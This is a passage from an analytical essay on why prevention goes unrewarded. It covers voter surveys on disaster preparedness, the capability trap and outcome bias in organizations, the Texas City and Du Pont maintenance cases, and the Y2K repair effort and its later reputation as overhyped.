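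In a poll taken two weeks before California's 2006 vote on a flood-defense measure, 60 percent of likely voters with an opinion supported it, and 64 percent of voters then voted for it. Stated support carried over to the ballot in this case, but a single case cannot establish that such polls are accurate.

Vague wording is a more serious problem, because people can all support "disaster prevention" while imagining different projects. The 2035 Initiative's *Public Favors Building Barriers Over Moving Away* reports that people in the United States and Germany preferred protective barriers to incentives for relocation, even for areas that flood often. In a poll described in FOX 29's *This is how Americans think the government should respond to natural disasters*, about 80 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to help communities rebuild and about 70 percent wanted it to play a major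 role in tracking and warning of dangerous weather, but only 56 percent wanted it to lead in fighting climate change. A governor who proposed a particular canal or a ban on building near a river could face opposition that would not show up in a poll about prevention in general.

Opponents would exploit this. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain why it is needed. Those conditions are hard to meet, because a rival could call even a sound project wasteful and could end its bipartisan support simply by opposing it. Trexler and Mullin gave their pro-spending candidate an opponent, but respondents heard little from the mayor beyond a quote in an article that, in its fuller versions,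 was mostly about the danger.

### Whether ignorance can explain the election returns

Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters lack information. This is plausible, since reporters covering a disaster concentrate on its immediate effects, and Trexler and Mullin note that coverage of local issues and politics at American newspapers has fallen by 60 percent or more on average. But a rough calculation suggests that ignorance is probably not the whole explanation.

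Suppose that hearing about a flood-control grant made a voter 10 percentage points more likely to support the president's party, roughly the increase in "definite" votes for the imaginary governor. By Healy and Malhotra's estimates, the party gains at most about 0.1 points when preparedness spending rises from $1 to $10 per person. Both figures can be right only if no more than one voter in a hundred heard about the extra money. If hearing about it added only 2 points, as many as one in twenty could have heard. The second case is easier to believe, since a grant competes for voters' attention with party loyalty, the economy and everything else in a presidential campaign. Most likely, few voters hear about prevention spending, and surveys exaggerate how much they would reward it if they did.

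Surveys and elections also differ in who judges relief. Most people in a national survey imagine help going to someone else, which may help explain why relief did so little for the hypothetical governor. In the county election returns, too, relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals.

None of these studies directly tested whether learning about prevention changes how people vote, which would mean telling randomly chosen voters about real prevention spending before a real election and then comparing their votes with those of other voters. Hartmann doubts that information campaigns would be enough in countries where people have rarely seen the government carry out a project well, and thinks seeing a successful project might do more.

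### What politicians believe about voters

Anderson and colleagues surveyed both the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. The legislators also said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. If so, informing voters might not be enough, because legislators would still give less weight to their views on preparedness.

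A study of local politicians in Canada by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, which Gilens and colleagues cite, found that those who believed voters look beyond the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. The belief may have made them more willing to invest, or politicians who already favored such investment may have assumed that voters agreed.

An experiment by Mullin and Hansen, also cited by Gilens and colleagues, gives better evidence that politicians respond to what they expect voters to know. When local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, they became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

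Surveys contradict legislators who think the public cares mainly about relief, but these legislators may still be right about what wins votes. A resident who favors flood defenses in a survey may vote based on taxes or schools. Flood victims also press their demands on officials, whereas the many people who each benefit slightly from prevention rarely do. A legislator who knows the survey results could therefore still conclude that relief is the safer choice.

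### Which explanations survive

The surveys are evidence against the idea that voters don't care about prevention, and they suggest that impatience plays only a small role. Private payments still help explain why relief wins votes in US counties, but the Malawian voters rewarded a plan that paid them nothing, so politicians can get credit for prevention without paying voters. Low visibility is the best-supported explanation, since people in several experiments favored prevention more after learning about the danger or what prevention could achieve. Distrust seems to matter mainly when people have reason to think a leader will profit.

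The experiments do not show whether voters would reward prevention without knowing what it had achieved. In Malawi a flood had tested the plan, and in Kim's imaginary town the flood was certain to come. Gilens and colleagues did not say whether any disaster followed the governor's spending. Nobody asked respondents to judge a mayor who raised taxes for a flood wall and then went ten years without a flood, the situation in which the preparedness paradox would be most likely to appear.

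When voters do not reward prevention they have not heard about, poor information is a more likely reason than their preferences. Politicians' beliefs probably add to the problem, but the evidence for that is thinner, and some of those beliefs may be accurate. Voters could learn from publicity that a flood wall exists and why engineers recommended it, but not, after ten years without a flood, whether they had needed it.

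## Inside organizations: how urgent work displaces prevention

A factory manager can learn far more about prevention than a voter can, because machines break down every week rather than once in a generation and maintenance records show who serviced what. Companies still neglect prevention. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses a model built from more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as cars, chemicals and oil, to explain how this happens. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

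### How the capability trap closes

A crew's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour. Repenning and Sterman call output per hour "capability" and treat it as a stock that grows with time spent on maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects, and shrinks as machines wear out and procedures go out of date. Much of the work that builds capability is prevention, because it stops breakdowns and defects before they happen.

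A manager who needs more output and can't hire anyone can ask people to work harder or have them improve the process. An extra hour of production yields one hour's output, while an hour of improvement raises the output of every later hour until the gain wears off. But improving something simple, such as the yield of a machine, takes a few months, and improving something as complex as product development can take several years. The effort may also fail. When a production line serving an important customer stops, the manager gets the line running and orders overtime instead of sending the crew to reliability training.

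At first people find the extra hours by skipping breaks and staying late. When they can't work any longer, they spend less time on improvement. Output rises immediately, because machines keep running for a while after a missed service.

Suppose a crew has 100 hours a week and can't work overtime. It spends 80 hours on production and 20 on improvement, and makes 10 parts per production hour, or 800 a week. A tenth of its capability wears away each quarter. Each weekly hour of improvement adds 0.05 parts an hour by the next quarter, so 20 hours just offset the loss. Head office then raises the target to 880 parts a week, and the crew shifts enough hours from improvement to production to meet it. The last column shows a crew that instead raises its improvement time to 30 hours.

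| Quarter | Hours producing | Hours improving | Parts per hour | Parts per week | Parts per week with 30 hours of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 10.0 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 88 | 12 | 10.0 | 880 | 700 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 9.6 | 880 | 735 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 9.1 | 880 | 767 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 8.3 | 829 | 795 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 7.5 | 746 | 820 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 6.7 | 672 | 843 |

The crew that cuts improvement meets the target for three quarters and still makes more in the fourth than it used to. Over the first year it produces about 45,100 parts, compared with about 39,000 for the crew that invests in improvement. Its total output falls behind only in the seventh quarter. A manager who is promoted after a year therefore leaves with an excellent record, and the successor takes over a crew whose output is about to collapse.

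By the seventh quarter, the first crew makes about 600 parts a week. If it went back to 20 hours of improvement, output would immediately drop to about 480, and the manager is already far below target. This is the capability trap, in which spending time on urgent problems leaves less for prevention and so leads to more urgent problems. The same feedback can also help a company, since a crew with fewer breakdowns has more time to prevent the next ones.

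The rates in this example are invented. Skipping improvement is sometimes right, since a plant that will close in a year would produce more by neglecting maintenance until then. Managers fall into the trap when they intend to stay in business and do not realize that the extra output now will reduce what they can produce later.

### Why managers blame the workers

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often learn the wrong lesson from experience when urgent work displaces prevention. Suppose a manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that the workers had been idle for six hours a week, three times the true figure.

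When capability later declines, the cause is months in the past, and the manager can see only that output has fallen again. The manager naturally concludes that the workers are slacking off and applies more pressure. Workers make this worse by hiding the shortcuts they take. If the manager discovers the shortcuts, they seem to prove that the workers can't be trusted. Repenning and Sterman call this whole pattern the self-confirming attribution error.

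They describe a project manager whose boss demanded a status report every hour until a faulty prototype worked. The team soon solved the problem, and the boss took this as confirmation of having acted decisively. But the team had already been working around the clock, and the reports had taken up some of its time.

At another company, the general manager wanted a new product development process that would raise output by 50 percent in two years, and launched many new projects in anticipation of the gains. The company spent millions on the process, but in most cases it had little effect. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers and a "Wild West culture". The engineers said they had never had time to take the training courses, and that most of one team had worked from seven in the morning to eight at night. Engineers elsewhere called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone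 hid defects, hoping someone else's would be found first.

The trap also affects who gets promoted. A company with frequent emergencies notices and promotes the people who resolve them, and they tend to favor others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he or she had risen by delivering programs under duress. As in the multitask model, people put their effort into the work that is rewarded, but here neglecting other work helps create the emergencies they are rewarded for resolving.

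These cases show that each step of the model can happen, since managers and engineers described many of the steps in their own words. The cases do not show how common the trap is, because Repenning and Sterman did not choose the companies at random. They also built the model from some of the same cases that illustrate it. The engineers had as much reason to blame their workload as the managers had to blame the engineers.

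Managers can erode an organization's capability even if they never blame anyone. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, studied two software organizations whose capabilities diverged despite similar settings and technology. They used a simulation to explain how this could happen. Managers look for the best workload by making small changes and watching the results, which seems sensible but leads them to overload their staff.

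Managers can overload a team before they see the harm, because the resulting faults are reported late. Suppose a team can sustain 20 new features per release, and its managers add one feature each time until something goes wrong. If customers take three releases to report the faults caused by overwork, the team will be working on 24 features when complaints arrive about the release with 21. It must then fix the faults from several overloaded releases while working on another. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the "adaptation trap". Comparing two similar organizations is more informative than studying one, but the two may have differed in ways the simulation leaves out.

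### Judging decisions by how they turn out

Outcome bias could also make organizations reward the wrong people. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students had all the relevant information the physician had.

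Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.7 points. But students gave both versions the same rating in 46 percent of comparisons, partly because many remembered their earlier answer. The outcome also made almost no difference to their view of a physician who had ordered a worthless test.

A much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), avoided the memory problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one outcome of the heart case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. Most thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who said it should not gave lower ratings after a death (0.96 against 1.71). Neither study included people who heard no outcome, so it is unclear whether success brings undeserved credit or failure brings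 undeserved blame.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge knows less than the person who made it. A director who can't tell whether an engineer checked a valve should become more suspicious if the valve fails. The director shows outcome bias if she still gives weight to the failure after learning everything the engineer knew.

Judging by outcomes harms prevention most when nothing goes wrong. A manager who skips an inspection, like an incumbent who neglects a precaution, usually ends up with the same clean record as one who paid for it, and spends less. Baron and Hershey also found that people thought more highly of a gamble when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. A careful manager would benefit from such a comparison, but a company seldom learns what would have happened without the inspection.

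A near miss is some evidence that the danger was real. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people use that information. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and also told some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses felt safer and chose the riskier option more often. Their choice was harder to justify because they had the failure data and didn't need to guess at the risk.

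Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate a hazard when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (Schneier on Security, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015). Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. Underestimating a hazard after a near miss resembles the preparedness paradox, except that the harmless outcome came from luck rather than preparation.

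People sometimes blame leaders for disasters that nearly happened. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* describes research by Mackin and Roese on when people hold political leaders responsible for near misses and how party loyalty affects that judgment. A near miss may therefore harm a manager more if rivals are already looking for faults.

### Credit for preventing and credit for fixing

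Few experiments directly compare the credit people get for preventing a problem with the credit they get for fixing one. Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues (2013) came close in *Prevention praised, cure preferred*. They gave 82 Dutch train passengers a story about a professor who had made a medical breakthrough. In one version, the breakthrough was a course that helped smokers quit, which cost €375 per person and saved one participant in forty from lung cancer. In the other, it was an operation for lung cancer that cost €3,750 and saved one patient in four. Both cost €15,000 per life saved.

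Each passenger read one version and rated the professor's achievement, including whether it deserved a pay raise, a promotion or a Nobel Prize. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, the operation scored 3.77 and the course 3.18. The passengers might have valued surgery above behavioral science, so a second study with 122 people replaced the course with a pill. The operation still scored higher, 3.76 to 3.31.

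Yet when participants had to choose between funding the operation and funding prevention, they leaned toward prevention in both studies. Meertens and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on food poisoning, by Corso and colleagues, that found the same reversal. People who heard about only one program would pay more for treatment, but when asked to choose between the two, over 70 percent picked prevention. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* also found a preference for prevention in direct comparisons, though it came mainly from one group of respondents. Overall, respondents would give up 12,241 healthy life years across the population to get prevention.

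This reversal may help explain the gap between surveys and elections. Gilens and colleagues explained both prevention and relief to respondents before asking about either, which invited a comparison. In daily life, people usually hear about one at a time. A plant manager who learns that one mechanic restarted a stalled line does not then learn about a breakdown another mechanic prevented.

The results on money were more mixed. The average amount people said they would donate did not differ significantly in either study. In the first study, their willingness to fund the professor's work ahead of nursing homes or alcohol prevention did not differ significantly either, but in the second the operation did better on both questions. Meertens and colleagues report one result in favor of the course, in a comparison with antismoking advertisements, but the averages in their table point the other way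 on the scale they describe.

Participants also wanted health insurance to cover 63 percent of the operation but 47 percent of the course. This is weak evidence of favoritism, since the cancer patient would still pay about €1,390 and the smoker only about €200.

Meertens and colleagues found that treatment's advantage came partly from its perceived urgency. They could not separate the effect of urgency from that of the odds of success, because the operation helped one patient in four and the course helped one smoker in forty. The comparison is realistic, since prevention usually helps a smaller share of people, as Rose pointed out. But it does not show that people undervalue prevention merely because it comes before illness.

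Leaders may also get too little credit for precautions that nobody sees them take. Open Forum's *Credit where it's due?* describes an experiment by Koh and colleagues in which a leader secretly chose between two options. The option that cost the leader more gave the group a 75 percent chance of success, and the other gave it a 25 percent chance. If group members started out thinking both choices equally likely, a success should have raised their belief that the leader chose the costlier option from 50 to 75 percent, and a failure should have lowered it to 25 percent. Koh and colleagues found that people were more likely to attribute good outcomes to luck than bad outcomes, so leaders got too little credit for success. In the formal models, even voters who reason perfectly learn little from a quiet term, and this experiment suggests that real people may learn less than they should.

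A bias against prevention could also affect who becomes a leader. In six experiments with 3,324 participants, people preferred leaders who promised progress even when they recognized that the situation called for maintenance (Ecker, Weitzel and Lammers, 2025, *Bias Toward Progress-Oriented Leaders*). According to *Researchers uncover a stubbornly persistent bias for progress-oriented leaders* (Dolan, 2025), participants put an imaginary country's budget into maintenance when they controlled it themselves, but still preferred a candidate focused on progress. They also liked maintenance policies less once the policies belonged to a candidate.

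Participants seem to have preferred the progress candidate because they assumed that someone who builds new things will also look after the old ones. When they read that this candidate had no interest in maintenance, they switched to the maintenance candidate. If so, they undervalued people who specialize in upkeep but not upkeep itself. The candidates were fictional and participants knew little else about them, so the effect may be smaller when a company promotes someone its directors have known for years.

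### Production against protection

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) that safe operation is hard to notice even for the people responsible for it, and called reliability a "dynamic non-event". Air traffic controllers, for example, constantly make small adjustments to keep aircraft apart, and as a result, nothing happens. Because the result never changes, people have nothing to pay attention to and may conclude that the adjustments are unnecessary.

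James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that every hazardous business has to divide its resources between production and protection. Managers get continuous, easily read information about production, such as barrels per day, but only sparse information about protection, which they tend to think about mainly after an accident or a frightening near miss. Reason added that companies often use safety improvements to increase production. For example, mine owners used the Davy safety lamp to work seams that had been too dangerous before, and explosions increased.

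Managers' short tenures add to the problem, as short terms do for elected officials. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) quotes John Downer's observation that managers hold their positions for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter.

The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how these pressures can combine. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had targeted budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. In the decade before the explosion, six releases from the same system had formed vapor clouds near the ground that happened not to ignite. Managers treated the refinery's low rate of personal injuries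 as a sign of safety, but that rate mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents and is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

An investigation of one accident cannot show how much budget cuts raise the risk in general. Many refineries cut their budgets without an explosion, and investigators who know the outcome may judge earlier decisions too harshly, as the students in Baron and Hershey's study did. The six vapor clouds are stronger evidence because they occurred before anyone knew there would be an explosion.

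### Companies that got out of the trap

Repenning and Sterman also describe two companies where prevention produced results that managers could measure. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. It spent 10 to 30 percent more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. After years of cost cutting, its mechanics were busy repairing breakdowns and had little time to prevent them.

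A team led by Winston Ledet turned a model of this problem into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant. Players who cut planned maintenance saved money at first but then had more and more breakdowns, while those who increased it had higher costs before costs fell. Players experienced in a few hours what would take months in a real plant. About 1,200 employees had played the game by the end of 1992.

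Du Pont measured the results by how long pumps ran between failures. In plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, this time rose by an average of 12 percent with each doubling of the plant's operating experience. In 23 comparable plants that had not adopted it, the average was 5 percent. At those rates, three doublings would increase the time between failures by 40 percent in the first group and 16 percent in the second. Direct maintenance costs fell 20 percent in the plants with the program and rose 7 percent in the others. This is better evidence than a single success story, though plants with more capable managers may have adopted the program sooner.

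The program succeeded, but one member of the team predicted that once the problems declined, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Company-wide cuts later reduced its staff and limited its expansion, although the cuts may have been unrelated to its success.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994, at the urging of an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer. Maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months. The managers kept going because they had seen the same rise in the game; they might well have stopped if they had not played it. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop burning waste butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but had not believed they had the time and authority to act.

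Pump failures at Lima fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and the program brought an estimated gain of $43 million a year while costing $320,000 a year. These figures come from conference papers and a personal communication, not an independent audit, and the count of failures starts three years before the program did. BP nevertheless announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery because it could not find a buyer at a satisfactory price. Two years later Clark USA bought it for $215 million. Repenning and Sterman connect the sale to the improvements, but even if they are right, BP had been ready to close a plant where prevention was working.

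Organizations can also reward a precaution without waiting to measure its results. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld retell the story of a seaman on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation. The officers could see the report and the disruption it caused, and they could commend him without knowing whether the tool would have destroyed an engine. Systems for reporting near misses apply the same principle more widely.

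Pumps fail often enough that Du Pont and Lima could see whether prevention was working, an advantage that many organizations lack. A fall from 640 failures a year to 131 is unmistakable. Major explosions are so rare that a refinery would probably go many years without one whether or not it had a safety program. Its managers would have to judge the program by more frequent warning signs and choose the right ones. At Texas City, managers would have learned much more from a count of vapor releases than from the injury rate.

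## Y2K: a repair that worked and was then called unnecessary

Du Pont's managers could watch pump failures decline over several years, but the people who prepared computers for the year 2000 (Y2K) saw most of their results in a single night, when very little went wrong. Most Americans now remember Y2K as an exaggerated problem. It provides better evidence than most cases in which little goes wrong, because every country faced the same deadline and some prepared much less than others.

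### How two missing digits caused failures

Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, because storage was expensive in the 1960s and programmers didn't expect their work to last until 2000. Martyn Thomas's 2017 lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* gives the example of payroll software that handled a government subsidy for employees with children at Berlin's German Opera. Thomas led Deloitte's international work on Y2K, so the lecture is an insider's account.

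A program can find a child's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, the sums are:

- In 1999: 99 − 95 = 4
- In 2000: 00 − 95 = −95

With two-digit years, a child born in 1995 has an age in 2000 of 00 minus 95, or -95, which becomes 95 if the program ignores the minus sign. The opera's software treated children born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied their parents the subsidy.

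A similar error led a video store in New York State to bill a customer $91,250 for one film, which is $2.50 a day for 36,500 days. Sorting by date also failed because 00 comes before 99, so an automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve as its latest bulletin.

Many machines also contained embedded systems, chips that kept the date, though they often used it only to label records. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those would have gone wrong in 2000. Kraft had to check them all because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

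### Who made the repair and what it cost

Programmers had discussed the problem since the 1980s, but few managers acted. Thomas cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organizations in which 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organizations had done a full audit. Some programmers had assumed they would be in another job by the time the fault mattered. This early neglect fits the incentive claim, since anyone who paid for four-digit years in the 1980s would have waited more than a decade for any benefit.

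Pressure from auditors changed this. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the American effort. The British government set up a company called Action 2000, and the World Bank funded the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center. Most of the work fell to the companies and agencies that owned the computers.

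To fix the Y2K problem, organizations first had to list their systems and find the dates in them. Then they could expand every year to four digits, which was the most reliable solution but expensive, or replace the whole system. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for guessing the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing only postponed the fault, because in 2020 the same program would read 20 as 1920.

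Nobody knows what the Y2K work cost, because organizations never agreed on how to count it. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives estimates from two government offices, two market research firms and a journalist.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
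| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 to $225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at only $200 billion. Estimates vary widely partly because many organizations multiplied their lines of code by a standard price, often a dollar a line. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 a line, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought the price down to a few cents. A bank with 50 million lines would report a cost of $50 million at a dollar a line, though a late starter could do the same work for $2.5 million at five cents a line. Some of the money also paid for new computers that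 companies would soon have bought anyway.

Figures for single agencies are more useful for judging whether the repair was worthwhile. According to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), Britain's tax authority spent £30 million, and a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. On those figures, the repair was worthwhile if the chance of such a failure without it was above 10 percent. The estimate of the potential loss may be too high, because it came from the government that had paid for the repair.

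### What failed despite the repairs

Tests before 2000 are the best evidence that the fault was dangerous, because they don't depend on how New Year's Day turned out. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler moved the clocks at an assembly plant forward to December 31, 1999, the security system locked and nobody could get in or out. Visa found that about a tenth of card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

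Some systems that processed future dates failed before 2000 began. In the last days of December 1999, card terminals supplied by the bank HSBC began rejecting cards across Britain because they checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

After the date change, the Senate committee collected hundreds of reports of failures, none of which caused serious disruption. For example, a fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The committee could not verify every report, and some of the failures, such as a half-hour power cut in Nevada, may have had nothing to do with Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) lists confirmed cases, including 87 minor failures in Sweden and 47 in Japan. The Center also issued a global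 alert about kidney dialysis machines that did not disinfect themselves properly, but it knew of no injuries.

Thomas's lecture lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, which is hard to reconcile with the official reviews. The Senate committee found only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants, and the Center reported non-critical faults at two Spanish plants. The official accounts are more credible because Thomas relied on a news item that is no longer online.

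Some repairs caused new problems. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterward it received only a small amount of data from five satellites. In Milwaukee, software that a phone company had updated for Y2K filled the government pages of the directory with errors.

The most harmful failure that Thomas describes began in January 2000, when a computer system in nine British hospitals started miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. The risk of Down's syndrome depends heavily on the mother's age, so more than 150 women got wrong test results. Women whom the laboratories should have classed as high-risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies had the condition. In June 2000 the minister in charge, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament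 that she had received no reports of serious problems since April (Hansard, 2000).

### From relief to ridicule

As the date changed, reporters were already asking officials whether Y2K had been overhyped. Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, replied that it was too early to tell (Nextgov, *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?*, 1999). Keith Rankin (2000) reported in his New Zealand column, *Rankin On Thursday*, that by January 6 some people were claiming that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented it for profit. A week later an editorial in The Harvard Crimson defended the repair against the "many" who were complaining about the hype and the billions spent. In February the Center described second-guessing by outsiders as the main issue national coordinators had faced.

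Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, describes how little recognition programmers got. One recalled that the reward for a five-year project was lunch and a pen. Koskinen, who spent the night of the date change on a plane to show that flying was safe, said of the repair, "If nobody had done anything, I wouldn't have taken the flight."

Polls show that most Americans did not immediately turn against the repair. On December 28, 1999, 59 percent considered the warnings a necessary precaution and 38 percent an unnecessary overreaction (Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000)). On January 2, 63 percent attributed the small number of problems to the time and effort spent on fixing them, and 32 percent said the problems had not been serious to begin with (CBS News' *Poll* (2000)).

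By January 2024, opinion looked very different. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K, 14 percent chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed" and 68 percent chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources".

The change in wording probably accounts for part of this difference. Someone who thought that the fault was real but that governments overspent could have credited the repair in 2000 and called the problem exaggerated in 2024 without changing their mind, so the 68 percent do not all think Y2K was a hoax. The 2024 sample also included people who were children in 1999. Even so, the reversal is so large that many people must have changed their view of Y2K.

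The quiet outcome alone did not produce the preparedness paradox on January 2, because most people credited the repair while they still remembered hearing about it. That credit may have faded later because the warnings were more memorable than the work. In 2024, 72 percent of respondents recalled that most other people had been worried, but only 32 percent recalled being worried themselves.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

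In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin accepts that the fault existed and that critical systems needed repair beforehand. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had predicted in 1999 that little would happen, argues that organizations should have handled everything else by "fix on failure", correcting a program only after it went wrong, as people already did with most software faults.

His main evidence is that countries that did little to prepare had no serious failures, and neither did the many small firms and schools that had made no repairs. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Governments in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw nonessential embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared.

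Quiggin also argues that the size of the danger should have been clear by 1999. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs already had to handle dates in 2000. The Gartner Group had predicted that 35 percent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is stronger for accounting programs than for machines that check only the current date, which would not have failed until 1 January 2000.

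Predictions about embedded systems were the least accurate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. The earlier forecasts were therefore at least 2,000 times too high.

### Why countries that did little had few failures

Defenders of the repair reply that less prepared countries depended less on computers. This is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old programs.

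A better reply is that Italy did more than its reputation suggests. International Data Corporation estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line. The Center used telephone lines as a rough measure of how many computer systems a country had. The United States spent $195 per line that year, but most American spending came before 1999. If the same firm's estimate of $134 billion for all American spending is right, the United States spent about $780 per line altogether, so Italy may have spent as little as an eighth as much per line. Bulgaria is a stronger example for the skeptics. It spent $2 on the Center's index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, compared with $318 in Sweden.

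Late starters also benefited from work that others had paid for. Once a manufacturer had corrected its software, customers everywhere could use the new version. Engineers who had tested power stations and elevators could tell others which parts were safe. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that Motorola spent part of its $225 million budget helping Asian suppliers find faults and supporting paging and radio networks in Italy. The Senate committee thought outsiders had also underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some countries turned their clocks back, which avoided the fault for a while.

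Quiggin doubts that shared information can explain much, because experts had insisted on checking vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't wait too, if late starters could rely on others. Australia might well have saved money by waiting, but someone had to develop the tools first. A country that waited also couldn't have known that the price of repairs would fall, since forecasters expected it to rise.

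Another reply is that many failures went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). In Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, someone in the financial industry described a steady run of minor faults and said firms kept quiet partly because they feared lawsuits.

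Unreported failures support Quiggin's case as much as they weaken it. Before the date change, surveys found that over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K failures, nearly all of them unknown to the public. The companies had fixed those faults without inconveniencing anyone, so fixing faults as they appeared was evidently enough for most systems. But this argument applies only to faults that someone notices. The hospitals could not fix the error in their Down's syndrome tests when it appeared, because they did not know about it.

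### Whether the repair was necessary and how much was too much

Countries that spent much more on Y2K repairs fared little better than those that spent less. This comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because even countries that did little used software that others had corrected.

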